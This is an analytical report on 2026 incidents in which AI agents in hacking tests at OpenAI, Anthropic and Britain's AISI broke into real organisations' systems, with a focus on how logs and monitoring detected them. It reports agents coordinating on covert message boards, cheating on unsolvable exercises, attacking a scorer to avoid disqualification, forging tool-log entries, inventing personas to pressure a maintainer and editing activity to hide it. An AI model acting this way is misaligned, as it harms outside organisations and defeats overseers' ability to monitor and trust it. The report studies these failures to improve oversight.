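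Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, describes how the company found out. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research network. While investigating that alert on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

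The discovery was partly luck. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, six days after the last intrusion at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert. Hugging Face might still have traced the server name to OpenAI, but the discovery would then have depended on an investigator outside the company that ran the agents.

#### The earlier warnings

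Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using an internal software store as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

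On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, preserved its contents and closed the security gaps they knew about. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

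Two weeks before the breach, people at OpenAI had traced the message board to a particular test. A fuller log would probably not have changed their decision. They needed to recognise that isolated agents were working together and tell someone who would stop the test.

After the attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning traces and outputs of millions of past runs. In one of the training runs that produced the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have, had risen sharply. Attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure had also increased. OpenAI had this evidence before the attack, but it had focused its monitoring of reasoning traces on internal coding work rather than research runs. OpenAI acknowledges that this behaviour was easier to find once its staff knew what to look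 for.

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company is judging its own system on an incident it already understood, and it gives no figure for false alarms. Staff had also let the test continue after an alert two weeks before the breach. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, and this new rule may matter more than the new software.

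### How outsiders read the transcripts

Three outside researchers also examined the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back when they raised questions about gaps in the data.

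One of the researchers' two main sources was a copy of the storage area that the agents had used as their main message board. It held about 20 million entries, of which about 1.2 million began with "zz", the agents' usual way of marking a message. The researchers sorted most of these into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. An OpenAI researcher helped them check that the other entries did not look like deliberate communication.

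The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, it added an overlapping set of 1,196, found by searching for traces of the message board. This wider search also picked up agents that had used the board without attacking anyone. Without their transcripts, the researchers could not have worked out what share of the board's users joined the attack.

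Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, the whole set contained about two billion words, which would take one person about 75 years to read. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search the transcripts and select a small number of passages for them to read. The search used roughly $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided for free, and the researchers took no payment.

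They checked that the set was complete by drawing 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the recorded share was a little over 90%.

#### What they established

About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent coordinated much of the early work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received tasks that originated with it.

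The transcripts also help explain why the agents cooperated. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the board. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents quickly found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but in their reasoning traces they expressed concern that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI never ran such a check, so the cheating would have succeeded anyway.

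OpenAI's report gives a different motive, presenting the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the exercises. The outsiders' account seems better supported, because many agents had already concluded that their exercises had no legitimate solution to steal. Both groups had access to the agents' reasoning and published their accounts on the same day. If the outsiders had not read the transcripts, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

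#### Gaps and false entries

The record was extremely detailed but lacked some basic information. Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated these and checked their method against the exact times of 20 tool calls. When an agent's environment reset, recent activity could disappear from its transcript. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, and the researchers do not know why.

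At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries in which an agent appeared to run one command but had actually run another. In one test, the agent appeared to print "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the false entries the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers could not rule out better forgeries. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' findings unless OpenAI was referring to different runs or a different set of logs.

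The copy of the message board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but they can't rule it out. Regularly publishing a hash of the board's contents would have considerably reduced this doubt.

The AI analysts made mistakes too. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped with the analysis, also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one.

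OpenAI also limited the researchers' investigation. It set the period at 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the later attack on its own network. The researchers could not examine its safeguards or its handling of the incident, or run the internal model, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

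### Anthropic's old transcripts

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and the same day Anthropic found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirms that the transcript review uncovered the incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

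Anthropic does not explain how it searched the transcripts. Reviewing them all by hand would have taken 2,350 hours at one minute each, so software must have done most of the searching. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it found in two days what it had overlooked for about three months, which is encouraging for anyone who keeps old logs.

The transcripts also let Anthropic compare how its models responded to signs that their targets were real. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that helped run the tests, Claude had wrongly been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In all four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was a real company but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation and published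 a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal test model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

A log of network connections would have shown all three models attacking outside systems. It could not have shown whether a model was mistaken about its surroundings or attacked despite understanding them, and these two problems need quite different remedies.

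Anthropic concludes that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' aims match what people want. That may be right, but Anthropic was judging its own models from transcripts, and outsiders had not yet reviewed those transcripts when it published its conclusion on 30 July. It was discussing an independent review with METR and planned to release one lightly redacted transcript. It also admitted that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner.

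### An Australian Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines on 18 June when it reportedly got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of the government-run Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, reports that the agent opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Australian officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information.

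OpenAI reportedly learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, which would be 84 days after it happened. These dates are less well documented than those of the other incidents, and it is unclear how the company found out or who read the agent's transcript.

"No known access" to personal information is a weaker claim than "no access", so some doubt remains. Settling the question would require comparing OpenAI's record of the agent's actions with the portal's server logs, because either record alone could be incomplete. After 84 days, one of them might already have been deleted.

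### The British institute's 122 test runs

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to a government-operated AI facility. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). That department refused to release ministers' AI conversations. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in AISI's hacking tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI ran the tests on its own research systems, but the models came from companies.

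According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The testing team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved.

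Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the runs contained 212,840 messages, or about 1,700 each. AISI identified 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, in which an agent invented several people to pressure a software project's maintainer to accept its malicious code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. A later visitor to the project's page might have seen only the edited version, and the idea of a new identity could have appeared only in the agent's reasoning.

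The records of the agents' instructions also helped to explain their behaviour. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without exceeding its remit. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed. Even with the transcripts, AISI could not establish when, or how far, the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and it calls the evidence mixed.

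AISI found the problem through its general security monitoring. It was not monitoring the agents as they worked, and it said that doing so could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner. It has since begun to introduce such monitoring, is checking past tests for similar behaviour, and plans an independent review by METR.

### How long discovery took

The delays below run from the first known unauthorised access or action to the operator's discovery of it.

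| Incident | Date of event | Operator's discovery | Delay | What led to the discovery | When the operator told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days | An alert about a separate attack, then matching evidence from Hugging Face | 20 July |
| Claude models at three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | A search of old transcripts, after OpenAI's announcement | 27 July, though Anthropic could not reach one of them |
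| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | 18 June | August, reportedly | About 6 to 11 weeks | Unclear | 10 September, reportedly |
| Agents in AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | Up to 3 days | Network monitoring | Before AISI published its report |

Logs made it possible to reconstruct the incidents in detail, but detection often came late or depended on outsiders. In the three better-documented cases, routine reading of transcripts did not reveal the breach, though the transcripts became useful once someone had a reason to open them. At OpenAI and AISI, security tools that monitor network traffic and account activity raised the first alerts. Anthropic investigated only because another company had announced a breach. This supports keeping the ordinary event logs that security rules already require, because they can trigger an alarm even though they are not enough to explain it.

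The incidents also strengthen the case for keeping transcripts longer than usual. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, as AI companies often do with business customers' prompts, the April ones would have been gone by the end of May, almost two months before it searched them.

AISI had 122 runs to watch, while Anthropic had to search more than 141,000. The agent in AISI's case also happened to use a network that security tools often treat as suspicious, and the same behaviour might have gone unnoticed for much longer over a less conspicuous connection. AISI's short delay therefore does not show that governments detect incidents faster than companies do.

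Four disclosed cases, three of them from companies, are also far too few to estimate a typical delay. They exclude incidents that nobody has found, and may exclude those that operators stopped within minutes and never publicised. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

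An agency running AI on a classified network might find it harder to get the kind of help that OpenAI got from Hugging Face. Hugging Face published what it knew within days and compared evidence with OpenAI as soon as OpenAI asked. If an agent on a military network damaged another office's systems, that office might classify the incident and tell few people. If the agent broke into a foreign government's computers, that government would be unlikely to share its logs with the suspected attacker.
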